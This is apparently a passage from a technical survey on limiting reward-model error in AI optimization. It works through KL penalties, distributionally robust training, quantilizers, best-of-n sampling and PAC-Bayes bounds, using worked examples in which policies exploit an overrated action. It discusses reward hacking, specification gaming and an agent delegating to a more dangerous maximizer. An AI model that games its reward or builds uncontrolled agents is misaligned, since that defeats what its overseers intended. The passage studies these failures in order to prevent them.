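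The reason is the missing constant. Without the uniform prior, the adversary's constraint limits the sum of exp(λΔ) over the actions, whereas the KL version limits the average. Leaving all rewards unchanged gives a sum of N, which breaks the constraint whenever there is more than one action. The worst "reduction" becomes (1/λ)·log ρ(a), which is never positive, so the adversary only raises rewards, and a guarantee against that does not sound like insurance. In the two-action example at λ = 1, the objective with the entropy bonus is about 1.654, which is higher than either action's score.

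Brekelmans and colleagues put the uniform prior back into the constraint. The set of rewards that satisfy the constraint then includes the original rewards, and a heavier penalty makes the set larger, as one would expect of a more cautious policy.

The two versions are the same guarantee. Subtracting (log N)/λ from every reward in the entropy version's set, and from its floor, produces the KL version. In the two-action example, subtracting 0.693 turns 1.654 back into 0.961. The policy and its reward in any given situation are the same either way, so the dispute is about how to describe the guarantee. A claim that a policy is robust to some set of rewards therefore means little without the floor.

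### Robustness in the preference data

Developers can also apply DRO earlier in RLHF, when they train on people's comparisons of responses. Future users may differ from the people who supplied the comparisons, or may ask about different things, so developers can put a KL ball around the distribution of comparisons and train for the worst distribution in it. This gives more weight to comparisons that the model predicts badly. This safeguard differs from the KL penalty on the policy because the ball surrounds the training data, not the reference model's responses.

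Whether the adversarial tilt helps depends on why the model predicts some comparisons badly. Suppose 95% of comparisons have a loss of 0.2 and the other 5% have a loss of 3. With α = 2, the tilt raises the share of high-loss comparisons from 5% to about 18%. This helps if those comparisons come from a neglected group whose preferences will matter later, but does harm if they are mislabeled.

For labeling mistakes, the optimistic tilt may be better. Kuhn and colleagues note that planning for the best distribution in the set recovers many estimators from robust statistics, which deals with outliers in data. In the example, the optimistic tilt would reduce the share of difficult comparisons to about 1.3%. A developer has to know something about the errors to choose between these opposite corrections. Neither would fix a mistake that people make in most comparisons, such as preferring a confident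 wrong answer to a hesitant correct one.

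## Quantilizers and the argument from a capped probability ratio

The robustness argument holds even if a reward model makes the same mistake every time, but only if large overestimates are exponentially rare under the prior. The guarantee for a rule called the quantilizer depends only on the average overestimate under the prior. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, introduced the rule in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, a 2016 workshop paper.

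A q-quantilizer ranks actions by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction q of the prior's probability. With q = 0.1, it samples from the best-scoring 10%, keeping the actions there in the same proportions as in the prior. If an action straddles the cutoff, only the part of its prior probability above the cutoff is included. At q = 1 the quantilizer is the prior, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer over the actions with nonzero prior probability.

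MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system designed to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. If the prior models what human traders do, plans that would crash the market are rare in it, and a quantilizer can make them only moderately more common, however profitable they look.

The proof takes one line. A quantilizer never gives an action more than 1/q times its prior probability, so for any cost c(a) that is never negative,

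E_ρ[c] = Σ ρ(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (π(a)/q)·c(a) = E_π[c]/q

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the prior's expected cost, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The proof doesn't use the proxy reward, so the bound holds even if an adversary chose the scores after studying the prior. The chooser also doesn't need to know the cost function, because the bound holds for every nonnegative one.

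The randomness is essential because a chooser who always takes the same action from the top 10% may be making a one-in-a-million action a million times likelier. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems for agents that are part of the world they act on, says quantilizing is appealing because it makes it possible to specify a safe class of actions without trusting any individual action in it.

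### The largest density ratio in place of KL

Let M be the largest density ratio ρ(a)/π(a) over all actions. The same proof works for any policy and gives

E_ρ[c] ≤ M·E_π[c]

The quantilizer bound is a change-of-measure inequality, like the one behind the PAC-Bayes bound, but it uses the largest density ratio instead of KL. The KL version depends on the prior average of an exponential, which a few extreme values can dominate. The ratio version uses only the ordinary prior mean, but it measures departure from the prior more strictly. KL is the average of the log ratio, so if the ratio never exceeds M, KL can't exceed log M. Capping the ratio at 10 therefore caps KL at about 2.3 nats, but a distribution with KL that low can still have a much larger ratio on some outcomes.

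Suppose one action in a million is a disaster with a loss of 1,000, and all others have zero loss. The prior's expected loss is 0.001, and a 0.1-quantilizer's is at most 0.01. A policy constrained only to stay within 2.3 nats of the prior in KL divergence could take the disastrous action about 20% of the time, for an expected loss of about 200. Inequalities based on other divergences give bounds between these two.

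To turn the result into a statement about true reward, let k be the prior's average overestimate, counting any underestimate as zero. Then a q-quantilizer satisfies

E_ρ[r\*] ≥ E_ρ[r̂] − k/q

If the overestimates have a heavy right tail but a finite mean, the allowance in the robustness argument is infinite, while k/q is still finite.

### Why quantilizers have the best guarantee

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among rules with this kind of cost limit. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the theorem for a reward with a visible part, the proxy, and a hidden part. Suppose the chooser knows only that the hidden cost is never negative and averages k under the prior. For any policy, an adversary can put the whole cost on the action whose probability the policy has raised most. If that action has prior probability p, a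 cost of k/p on it alone averages k under the prior and kM under the policy. The worst case is therefore exactly kM, and the policy's guaranteed true reward is

E_ρ[r̂] − kM

For a given M, the policy with the highest proxy reward gives the top-scoring action M times its prior probability, then does the same for the next one, and continues until the probabilities add up to one. This policy is the quantilizer with q = 1/M. So for every policy, some quantilizer has a guarantee at least as good.

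A policy that takes actions outside the prior's support has no guarantee, and in a continuous space neither does any rule that always takes one action. Carey points out that this includes rules that pick the action with the best trade-off between proxy reward and similarity to the demonstrations. The Gibbs policy avoids this problem when scores are bounded, because it spreads its probability and its largest probability ratio to the prior is finite.

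A quantilizer's expected proxy reward is the average score in the top fraction q of the prior. The analogous quantity in finance is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean loss in the worst fraction q of cases. CVaR equals the highest expected loss under any distribution whose density ratio to the nominal one is at most 1/q, so a planner who minimizes it is doing distributionally robust optimization with a ratio cap in place of a KL ball. As with KL, the quantilizer shifts probability toward high proxy rewards, while the planner's adversary shifts it toward high losses.

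The guarantee also determines the best q when k is known. Lowering the cutoff to admit one more action improves the guarantee whenever that action's score is above the guarantee reached so far. When scores vary continuously, the best cutoff v therefore satisfies

E_π[max(r̂ − v, 0)] = k

and the guaranteed true reward is v itself. Suppose the prior's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and k is 0.005. Then v is 0.9 and q is 0.1: the top tenth averages 0.95, and the deduction k/q is 0.05. If k is 0.02, the best q is 0.2 and the guarantee falls to 0.8. If k is 0.5, the best q is 1, and the chooser should simply draw from the prior.

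### Best-of-n sampling

A developer can't rank every response that a language model might write, but can use best-of-n sampling instead, which draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It returns a response a only if at least one of the n draws produced it, which has probability at most nπ(a). So the density ratio is at most n, and best-of-n has the same cost guarantee as a 1/n-quantilizer.

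If no two responses tie, best-of-n is a quantilizer with a random cutoff, the runner-up's score. Given that score, the winner is a random draw from the part of the prior that scores higher. The fraction of the prior above the cutoff averages 2/(n + 1). With n = 10, the winner outscores 91% of the prior on average, compared with 95% for the 0.1-quantilizer, which has the same cap on the probability ratio.

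Many papers state that the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference model is log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that this is only an upper bound. If the model has only two possible responses, each equally likely, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.6 at n = 100. The formula is accurate when every response is so improbable that the n draws are unlikely to contain duplicates. At n = 10 it gives 1.4 nats, compared with 2.3 for a 0.1-quantilizer whose cutoff doesn't split an action.

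Best-of-n can also come close to the Gibbs policy. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, modify it by setting the number of samples to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. When the scores are uniform between 0 and 1, this "best-of-Poisson" rule has at most 0.007 nats more divergence than the Gibbs policy with the same average score.

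Developers can make the scores uniform by replacing each one with its percentile under the prior. The quantilizer and best-of-n stay the same, because they use only the ranking, but the Gibbs policy changes. Its largest density ratio becomes λ/(1 − e^(−λ)), which is very close to λ once λ is above about 5. So KL-penalized choice has a modest ratio cap when the rewards are percentiles, but it may not with raw scores, because an action slightly ahead in rank can be far ahead in score.

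### The three-action example at equal KL

In the earlier example, the prior assigns probability 0.9 to an ordinary action, 0.0999 to an excellent one and 0.0001 to an exploit. The proxy overrates only the exploit. The table compares three rules, each with a KL divergence of about 2.3 nats from the prior.

| Rule | Ordinary | Excellent | Exploit | Largest ratio | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
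| 0.1-quantilizer | 0 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.800 | 0.799 |
| Best of 70 | 0.001 | 0.992 | 0.007 | 70 | 0.801 | 0.794 |
| Gibbs, λ = 20 | 0.021 | 0.929 | 0.051 | 507 | 0.804 | 0.753 |

The Gibbs policy has the highest proxy reward, as it must at a given divergence. It gets 0.004 more proxy reward than the quantilizer but 0.046 less true reward. It takes the exploit about 5% of the time, 507 times as often as the prior does. This adds only about 0.3 nats to the divergence, because KL weights the logarithm of that ratio by the exploit's 5% probability.

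Changing λ would not close the gap, since the Gibbs policy's true reward never rises above about 0.76 in this example. At lower divergences, though, the choice of rule hardly matters. At 1 nat, the true reward is about 0.70 for the Gibbs policy and about 0.71 for the quantilizer.

The example suits the quantilizer because the exploit is rare and has the top score. If the exploit's prior probability were raised to 0.01, and the excellent action's lowered by the same amount, the 0.1-quantilizer would choose the exploit 10% of the time and its true reward would fall to 0.72. If the exploit's prior probability were 0.1 or more, the quantilizer would always choose it.

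The cap also lowers the achievable reward when the proxy is right. Suppose rewards are normally distributed under the prior and the proxy makes no errors. The 0.1-quantilizer then gains 1.75 standard deviations over the prior, while the Gibbs policy with the same divergence gains 2.15. The quantilizer gains less because it raises the probability of every action above its cutoff by the same factor, however high the action's reward.

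### How much the chooser knows about the prior's cost

The guarantee bounds expected cost by a multiple of the prior's mean cost, so it is worthless if that mean is large or unknown. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online essay, argues that nobody knows how to write down a distribution safe enough to sample from many times without ever producing a bad output. The natural substitute is a model trained on human behavior, but smaller values of q favor its more extreme outputs. The essay concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base model to the extent that it is more powerful. A reply in the discussion argues that quantilizers only need to be safer than maximizers, in cases where the training distribution is safe and light filtering is enough for the task.

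Sampling can sometimes bound the mean cost, k. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a chooser checks the true reward of 1,000 random draws from the prior and finds no overestimates. Then, with 95% confidence, the proxy overrates less than 0.3% of draws, so k is at most 0.003. In the three-action example, this guarantees the 0.1-quantilizer a true reward of at least 0.77, which is more than the Gibbs policy achieves at any λ. The checks would probably miss the exploit, but they still help because the quantilizer can make anything they missed at most 10 times more common.

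This calculation depends on overestimates being at most 1. A disaster with a cost of 100,000 and a prior probability of one in a million would add 0.1 to k, and 1,000 draws would almost certainly not include it. The theorem needs only a finite mean cost, although a comment on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* states that it requires an upper limit on each action's hidden cost. Without an upper limit, however, no number of samples can show that the mean is small.

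AI researchers worry that an agent could hand its task to a more dangerous agent. This is a standard objection to satisficing, which means accepting any action that is good enough, because building a maximizer may well be good enough. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid delegating to a maximizer if doing so is very unlikely under its prior. If the prior probability is one in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer would delegate with probability at most one in 100,000. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents. The cap gives little protection against this if the prior comes from people who routinely write and modify software agents.

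### Setting q

Another objection is that the designer has to choose q by hand. *MONA* (2025), a paper on a different method of preventing reward hacking, notes that the quantile is hard to tune and the right distribution is hard to find. *Embedded Agency* warns that q is tempting to adjust, because lowering it increases the risk but seems to improve performance until the system fails, perhaps suddenly.

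In the three-action example, for instance, lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the average score from 0.800 to 0.802 and lowers true reward only from 0.799 to 0.792. At q = 0.001, the score is 0.82 and true reward is 0.72. At q = 0.0001, the quantilizer always takes the exploit, with a perfect score and a true reward of zero.

The effect of shrinking q on true reward depends on the proxy's errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) studies the average value of a goal among candidates whose proxy score is in the top fraction α, which is a quantilizer's true reward with q = α. Harder selection keeps raising this average when the goal has a heavier tail than the errors. As the errors' tail becomes heavier relative to the goal's, harder selection eventually stops helping and can then lower the average. For best-of-n, Khalaf and colleagues prove that if true reward depends only on the proxy score,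 it either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once, so it can rise to a single peak and then decline. They find the peak by tuning n on responses for which they know both the proxy and true rewards.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyze best-of-n when the designer knows the reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's responses. They prove that a well-chosen n gives the best achievable guarantee when the policy it is compared with is within a fixed density ratio of the reference model. If n is too large, performance gets worse. On grade-school math problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while the reward model's scores stayed high.

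A large n does not always lead to reward hacking. For robot-control models, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that larger pools increasingly led to the selection of actions with overoptimistic scores. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) used a language model to choose each of an agent's actions from several candidates and found no significant increase in cheating. A judge labeled only 17 of 2,300 successful attempts as reward hacking. Both results are compatible with the cap, which limits how much more common bad actions can become in a single choice. Bad actions become more common only if the selector tends to rank them above the other candidates. Over a series of choices, these increases can multiply.

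A designer who has a bound on k can calculate q from the equation for the best cutoff, which answers the complaint that q is arbitrary. With the bound of 0.003 from 1,000 clean checks, the best q in the three-action example is 0.1. This method also removes the temptation that *Embedded Agency* describes, because the designer may lower q only after collecting evidence that the prior's overestimates are smaller. The choice of λ in the KL penalty raises the same problem, but a designer can solve it the same way only with a bound on the exponential average of the errors, which is harder to obtain.

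### When imitation or maximization is better

The optimality theorem assumes that hidden errors can make an action worse than its score but never better. Carey considers other assumptions in the paper and in the essay *When to use quantilization*. In the table, k is an upper limit on the prior's average overestimate, but underestimates now offset overestimates.

| Limit on each action's overestimate e | Policy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true reward |
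|---|---|---|
| At least −c | Quantilizer | E_ρ[r̂] − (k + (1 − q)c)/q |
| At most c | Maximizer or prior | The larger of max r̂ − c and E_π[r̂] − k |
| No limit | Prior | E_π[r̂] − k |

In the second case the hidden loss is limited but hidden gains are not. An adversary can put an enormous hidden gain on an action that the quantilizer has dropped. This gain keeps the prior's average overestimate low while every other action has the maximum hidden loss of c. The quantilizer then loses c, as the maximizer does, and has a lower score than the maximizer. With no limit in either direction, the adversary can make the quantilizer's loss as large as it likes in the same way, so only the prior has a guarantee.

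Even the first case is sensitive to small underestimates. With k = 0.0001 and q = 0.1, the deduction is 0.001 if the proxy never underrates an action. If the proxy may underrate any action by up to 0.01, the deduction rises to 0.091, because many small underestimates could offset larger overestimates in the average. A chooser who can measure overestimates separately avoids this problem, since the earlier guarantee counts underestimates as zero.

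Separate measurement doesn't help if ordinary actions often have very large effects in both directions. Suppose half of the prior's actions eventually do 100 units of unforeseen good and the other half do 100 units of harm. The effects cancel out on average for someone who imitates the prior, but the average harm is 50, and a 0.1-quantilizer's guarantee would have to allow for 500. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

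*When to use quantilization* argues that a fully general, autonomous task belongs in the case with no limits, because its actions could have complex effects far into the future. The quantilizer's assumptions may fit some narrower tasks, provided that a modest improvement on human performance is enough, everything important is present in either the proxy or the demonstrations, and the proxy varies enough to make departing from imitation worthwhile. The essay leaves open whether any important task meets these conditions.

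Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, using recordings of human play as the prior. In a game with a hopping robot, for example, the proxy was how far the robot leaned forward, while the true reward depended on how long it kept going and how far it traveled. The quantilizers were neural networks trained to copy the recordings with the best proxy scores. These networks only approximated a quantilizer, so the exact ratio cap did not apply to them. In all three environments they earned more true reward than agents trained to maximize the proxy, which got high proxy scores in unintended ways. Compared with plain imitation, the 0.01-quantilizer did much better with the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two environments. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only environment that satisfied the theorem's assumption about hidden errors.

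### The quantilizer as a maximizer with few bits

Some critics regard a quantilizer as little more than a maximizer with a limited description length. If a pseudo-random generator draws a fixed list of plans from the prior, a plan in the top fraction q will usually appear within the first few multiples of 1/q entries. Specifying its position takes about log₂(1/q) bits, which is about 10 bits for q = 0.001. A maximizer limited to a few more bits than that can therefore match the quantilizer's proxy reward.

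The converse holds if the prior favors short plans, giving each n-bit plan a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. A quantilizer with q near 2⁻ⁿ then scores at least as well as the best n-bit plan. Because of this equivalence, anyone who thinks a powerful maximizer would be dangerous even with a very restricted output has a reason to reject quantilizers too.

But the two rules are equivalent only in proxy reward, and their costs can differ. If the chooser draws a fresh list of n entries from the prior and takes the best one, the rule is best-of-n, and the expected cost is at most n times the prior's. How useful this cap is depends on the prior. Among short computer programs, a very harmful one may be as likely as any other of its length, so even a small multiple of the prior's cost could be unacceptable. A prior based on human behavior can make the same cap much more useful. Suppose people steer a robot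 by joystick to make coffee and succeed about half the time. A 0.25-quantilizer reproduces the best quarter of their attempts, which is like letting an optimizer choose two bits of the random seed for a human imitator.

A quantilizer also provides little optimization when measured in bits. Selecting from the top thousandth of the prior takes about 1,000 samples and provides 10 bits, and each further bit doubles the number of samples. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* expresses doubt that this could compete with training a larger model. Developers could reduce the computation by training a new model on the selected outputs, so that they do the sampling only once, but the new model would keep the ratio cap only to the extent that it reproduced the quantilizer's probabilities.

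## Whether proxy error behaves like sampling error

The PAC-Bayes guarantee assumes that each plan's score would be right on average if the chooser repeated the tests. Suppose a chooser tests delivery routes in a simulator that leaves out rain. Every route across a floodplain scores too high, by about the same amount in each batch of simulated days. Running more simulations makes the scores more precise but doesn't correct this error. Whether the learning-theory argument applies to RLHF depends first on how closely a reward model's errors resemble this one.

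### The bound for a fixed proxy

Part of the argument needs no sampling. For any fixed proxy with overestimate e, the inequality from the robustness argument still holds for every ρ:

E_ρ[r\*] ≥ E_ρ[r̂] − (KL(ρ‖π) + log E_π[exp(λe)])/λ

The log term does not depend on ρ, so the Gibbs policy still maximizes the right side. The inequality holds with certainty because nothing in it is random. But without independent tests to bound the log term, the chooser has to know its value or assume a bound on it.

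When the log term is at most zero, the errors satisfy the constraint that Brekelmans and colleagues derived for the adversary. A proxy that errs only upward never satisfies it, so the chooser has to subtract an allowance from every score. The smallest one that works is

c = (1/λ)·log E_π[exp(λe)]

Subtracting c doesn't change the Gibbs policy, only how much true reward the chooser can claim. When λ is near zero, c is close to the average overestimate under π. As λ grows, c approaches the largest overestimate among actions with positive probability under π.

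In the three-action example, where the proxy overrates only the rare exploit, c is 0.54 at λ = 20. The Gibbs policy's divergence of 2.31 nats adds 0.12, so the bound on its average overestimate is about 0.65, while the actual overestimate is about 0.05. The policy's average proxy reward is 0.80, so the inequality guarantees only that its average true reward is at least 0.15. Its average true reward is in fact 0.75, compared with 0.53 for the prior.

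Some of this gap is avoidable. The inequality holds for every positive λ at once, so the chooser can use a different value, t, in the bound without changing the policy. With t = 8.5, the bound on the overestimate falls from 0.65 to 0.32. No bound that uses only the error distribution and the KL divergence can do better, because another policy with the same divergence takes the exploit 32% of the time. All of that policy's divergence comes from favoring the exploit, whereas most of the Gibbs policy's 2.31 nats come from shifting probability from the ordinary action to the excellent one, which involves no error.

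A chooser who knew the distribution of errors could use the inequality to set λ. In the example, the guaranteed true reward is highest near λ = 6.7, at 0.563, which is only slightly better than drawing from the prior. This choice of λ is cautious, since the true reward keeps rising until about λ = 17.

### When the overestimate grows like the square root of KL

The limit of s·√(2KL(ρ‖π)) on the overestimate, given earlier for normally distributed errors with mean zero, extends to all sub-Gaussian errors. If ē is the average overestimate under π, the errors are sub-Gaussian with parameter s when, for every t,

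E_π[exp(t(e − ē))] ≤ exp(t²s²/2)

For normal errors, s is the standard deviation. The limit becomes

E_ρ[e] ≤ ē + s·√(2KL(ρ‖π))

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves this law for rewards, and the same proof covers errors. Errors between −B and B satisfy the law with s = B. Mroueh considers bounded rewards unrealistic because most reward models have no fixed output range.

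The parameter s can be much larger than the standard deviation. In the three-action example, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.01. Using that as s gives a limit of 0.02 at λ = 20, less than half the actual overestimate. The condition holds at every t only if s is at least about 0.23, which raises the limit to 0.50. A developer who estimates s from the spread of errors in ordinary responses could therefore be far too optimistic.

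Even when the law holds, true reward can rise as the overestimate grows. Suppose true reward and error are independent and normally distributed under π, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.1, and that the errors average zero. At 2 nats, the Gibbs policy gains 0.36 in true reward and has an average overestimate of 0.09. Both grow as the square root of KL, so error always makes up a fifth of the proxy's gain, but true reward keeps rising with harder optimization. If the errors were strongly enough correlated with low true reward, harder optimization would reduce true reward from the start. With jointly normal rewards and errors, the covariance between r\* and r̂ is the same at every λ, so true reward cannot rise and then fall. The peak in the three-action example depends on errors that are far from normal.

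Mroueh also asks how results about the proxy transfer to the true reward. Let ρ\* be the Gibbs policy for the true reward at the same λ. Tilting ρ\* by λe produces the proxy's Gibbs policy, ρ_λ. Because KL(ρ_λ‖ρ\*) cannot be negative,

E_{ρ_λ}[e] ≥ (1/λ)·log E_{ρ\*}[exp(λe)]

This is a lower bound on the overestimate, so it also gives an upper bound on the gain in true reward. In the three-action example at λ = 20, the lower bound is 0.003, well below the actual overestimate of 0.05.

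To get a simpler ceiling, Mroueh assumes that this minimum, measured from the average overestimate under π, is at least δ times the divergence of ρ\* from π. If the proxy reward is sub-Gaussian under π with parameter σ, then

gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2KL(ρ_λ‖π)) − δ·KL(ρ\*‖π)

If the two divergences are equal, σ is 1 and δ is 0.25, the ceiling rises to 2 at 8 nats and falls back to zero at 32. Mroueh offers this as an explanation of why true reward can fall as a policy drifts from its reference model. But the explanation assumes that overestimation grows with the drift, and a ceiling does not guarantee any gain, whatever the divergence.

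If the proxy is wrong by at most B on every response, its gain under best-of-n sampling can exceed the true gain by at most 2B times the total variation distance from the reference model. This distance, which Mroueh bounds, is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any set of responses. With B = 0.1, the excess is at most 0.14 for n = 10 and at most 0.2 for any n. But the guarantee requires the reward model to be accurate about every response, including those that nobody has checked.

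### What sets λ

Sampling error and systematic error can occur together. Suppose the proxy is an average of n independent tests with range C, as in the PAC-Bayes section, but each plan also has a fixed bias b(a) that no repetition of the tests would remove. Hoeffding's inequality still controls the noise. The remaining steps of Catoni's proof then give, with probability at least 1 − ε and for every ρ,

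E_ρ[r\*] ≥ E_ρ[r̂] − (KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/ε))/λ − λC²/(8n) − (1/λ)·log E_π[exp(λb)]

If the biases average zero under π and are sub-Gaussian with parameter s, the last term is at most λs²/2. More tests reduce the noise term λC²/(8n) but not the bias term.

The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 plans with a uniform prior, rewards between 0 and 1, and a 5% chance of failure. The margin is the amount the chooser has to subtract from the top score.

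| Tests n | Best λ, no bias | Margin, no bias | Best λ, s = 0.05 | Margin, s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 126 | 0.157 | 73 | 0.273 |
| 2,000 | 398 | 0.050 | 87 | 0.228 |
| 20,000 | 1,259 | 0.016 | 89 | 0.223 |
| No limit | No limit | 0 | 89 | 0.223 |

With bias, the best λ levels off at √(2(KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/ε)))/s instead of growing without limit. A chooser who ignored the bias and used λ = 1,259 after 20,000 tests would have a bias term of 1.57, which makes the guarantee worthless.

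This gives developers a reason to keep a KL penalty no matter how much data they have, which the pure PAC-Bayes argument did not. But the size of the penalty now depends on s, and running more tests of the same kind neither reduces s nor helps estimate it. To estimate s, the chooser needs an independent measurement of the true reward, which for the delivery routes means sending some vans out in the rain.

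### PAC-Bayes bounds for RLHF

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, apply PAC-Bayes theory to a policy trained on an imperfect reward model. The true reward and the reward model's score both lie between 0 and 1. Developers fit the reward model to responses from a reference policy, which may be a mixture of earlier models. They then estimate the trained policy's penalized objective by drawing n prompts, sampling K responses to each, and scoring the responses with the reward model.

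Tang and colleagues bound the gap between this estimate and the objective that uses the true reward. Sampling error comes from the limited number of prompts and responses. Reward shift error comes from the reward model's mistakes on responses the trained policy generates. Clipping error comes from limiting each response's log density ratio to between −τ and τ, which developers often do to stabilize training. The penalty they compute is then no longer exactly KL.

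In the PAC-Bayes version, P is a prior over model parameters, fixed before the evaluation, and Q is any distribution over parameters, even one chosen afterwards. With probability at least 1 − ε, the gap is at most the sum of these terms:

| Source of error | Bound |
|---|---|
| Sampling | (1 + 2τ/λ)·(1 + 1/√K)·√((KL(Q‖P) + log(8/ε))/(2n)) |
| Reward model | E_Q[coverage factor]·√L |
| Clipping | (1/λ)·(average amount clipped from the log ratio) |

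L is the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution. The coverage factor is √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the policy's prompts and responses from that distribution.

KL(Q‖P) appears only in the sampling error. The RLHF penalty compares distributions over responses. It is the same whether the objective uses the true reward or the proxy, so it cancels out of the reward-model term. The penalty can help with reward-model error only by keeping the coverage factor small.

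For example, suppose a developer evaluates 100 saved versions of a model on 10,000 prompts with four responses each, and picks the best. With a uniform prior over the versions, KL(Q‖P) is log 100. If λ = 20, τ = 5 and ε = 5%, the sampling error is at most 0.050. If the reward model's root-mean-square error is 0.1 and the coverage factor is 3, the reward-model term is 0.30. Using ten times as many prompts would lower the sampling term to 0.016 but leave the reward-model term unchanged.

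The reward-model term can be quite accurate. In the three-action example at λ = 20, the root-mean-square error under the prior is 0.01 and the coverage factor is 5.9. Their product is 0.059, close to the actual overestimate of 0.051. But a developer could rarely do this calculation. Tang and colleagues note that L is usually unobservable because preference labels record which response people prefer, not its true reward.

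They also show that the coverage factor is at most the product of two factors, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in policy. If a developer collects preferences on homework questions and deploys the model to answer medical ones, the prompt factor may be large even if the model has not changed, and a KL penalty on responses cannot correct for the change in prompts.

Clipping leaves an error that no amount of evaluation data removes. In the three-action example at λ = 20, the exploit's log density ratio is 6.2 and the other two are between −4 and 4, so clipping at τ = 5 would reduce the penalty only for the exploit. This changes the average objective by only about 0.003, because the policy takes the exploit 5% of the time. For a policy fixed in advance, Tang and colleagues' bound is tightest with these numbers when developers clip about 4.4% of the log ratios, and that fraction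 shrinks as the amount of evaluation data grows.

Tang and colleagues' advice on spending follows the same division. Extra prompts and responses reduce only the sampling error. If processing a new prompt costs eight times as much as generating another response, their rule gives four responses per prompt. Preference data can lower L, and collecting preferences on responses closer to the trained policy's can lower the coverage factor, but they do not derive how many preference labels to buy.

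*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favorable result a few weeks earlier by a different method, algorithmic stability, which measures how much replacing one training prompt changes a trained policy's performance. The paper models the reward as a weighted sum of known features. If the training prompts cover nearly all the directions in which those features vary, the learned policy's shortfall from the best policy shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts. The rate does not depend directly on the number of features.

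Li and colleagues prove that training can recover the correct weights exactly, given full coverage and enough prompts. A finite sample is enough because they assume that the learner receives the true reward for every response. The limited data leave uncertainty about which prompts will come up, but introduce no errors in the scores. With a flawed reward of the same form, the theorem would guarantee convergence to the best policy for that flawed reward. Li and colleagues warn that using their guarantees in safety-critical settings without allowing for a misspecified model could lead developers to underestimate alignment errors.

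### Low training error and high regret

A small L does not always lead to a good policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Lukas Fluri and colleagues, 2024) studies regret, the true reward that a policy loses compared with the best available policy. The paper proves that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, there are data distributions on which the reward model reaches that error and the optimized policy still has high regret. The paper finds that similar problems persist when developers regularize the policy, as in RLHF.

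The three-action example shows how both results can be true. The proxy's average error under the prior π is only 0.0001, but the Gibbs policy at λ = 50 earns a true reward of about 0.03, when 0.8 was available. If proxy rewards lie between 0 and 1, however, the Gibbs policy cannot make any action more than exp(λ) times likelier than it was under π. The proxy therefore overestimates the policy's average true reward by at most exp(λ) times the average size of the error under π. At λ = 5 that factor is 148, so the overestimate is at most 0.015. At λ = 20 it is about 490 million, so the average error would have to be below one in a billion for the limit to be useful.

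*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, concludes that accuracy on held-out comparisons is not enough, because a reward model can predict those comparisons well and still be unreliable on the outputs that optimization makes more likely. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes one way this can happen. There, the reward combines true acceptability with a spurious feature that also raises an output's rating in the preference data. If the feature correlates with acceptability in the data but not in deployment, optimization can shift probability toward outputs that have only the feature. In the paper's two-output example, RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive in training.

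### The statistical part of a reward model's error

Defenders of the learning-theory argument can reply that a reward model is unlike a simulator that someone wrote by hand. Developers fit it to a sample of human choices, so chance accounts for some of its errors. The usual Bradley–Terry model assumes that a person prefers response a to response b with probability

1/(1 + exp(−(r\*(a) − r\*(b))))

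Liu and colleagues review results showing that the errors in the fitted parameters shrink as 1/√N for N comparisons when this model is correct and the comparisons cover the relevant features. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives related bounds for independently drawn comparisons, including a version that reweights the comparisons when the policy has moved away from the one that produced them.

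For this part of the error, a PAC-Bayes argument does work. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so measure both rewards from the same baseline. Suppose that, over repeated draws of the N preference labels, the fitted reward of each response is normally distributed around its true reward with variance v(a)/N, and that developers fixed π before collecting the labels. The steps of Catoni's proof then give, with probability at least 1 − ε and for every ρ,

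E_ρ[r\*] ≥ E_ρ[r̂] − (KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/ε))/λ − (1/λ)·log E_π[exp(λ²v/(2N))]

If every response's score has a standard error of 0.1, the last term is 0.1 at λ = 20. With 100 times as many comparisons, it falls to 0.001.

This guarantee can average over prompts as well as responses, and its KL term is then the average divergence per prompt that RLHF penalizes. The guarantees for logged data need a rule-level divergence because a log with one record per context gives a very noisy estimate for each context, whereas a correctly specified reward model uses all its comparisons to score each response.

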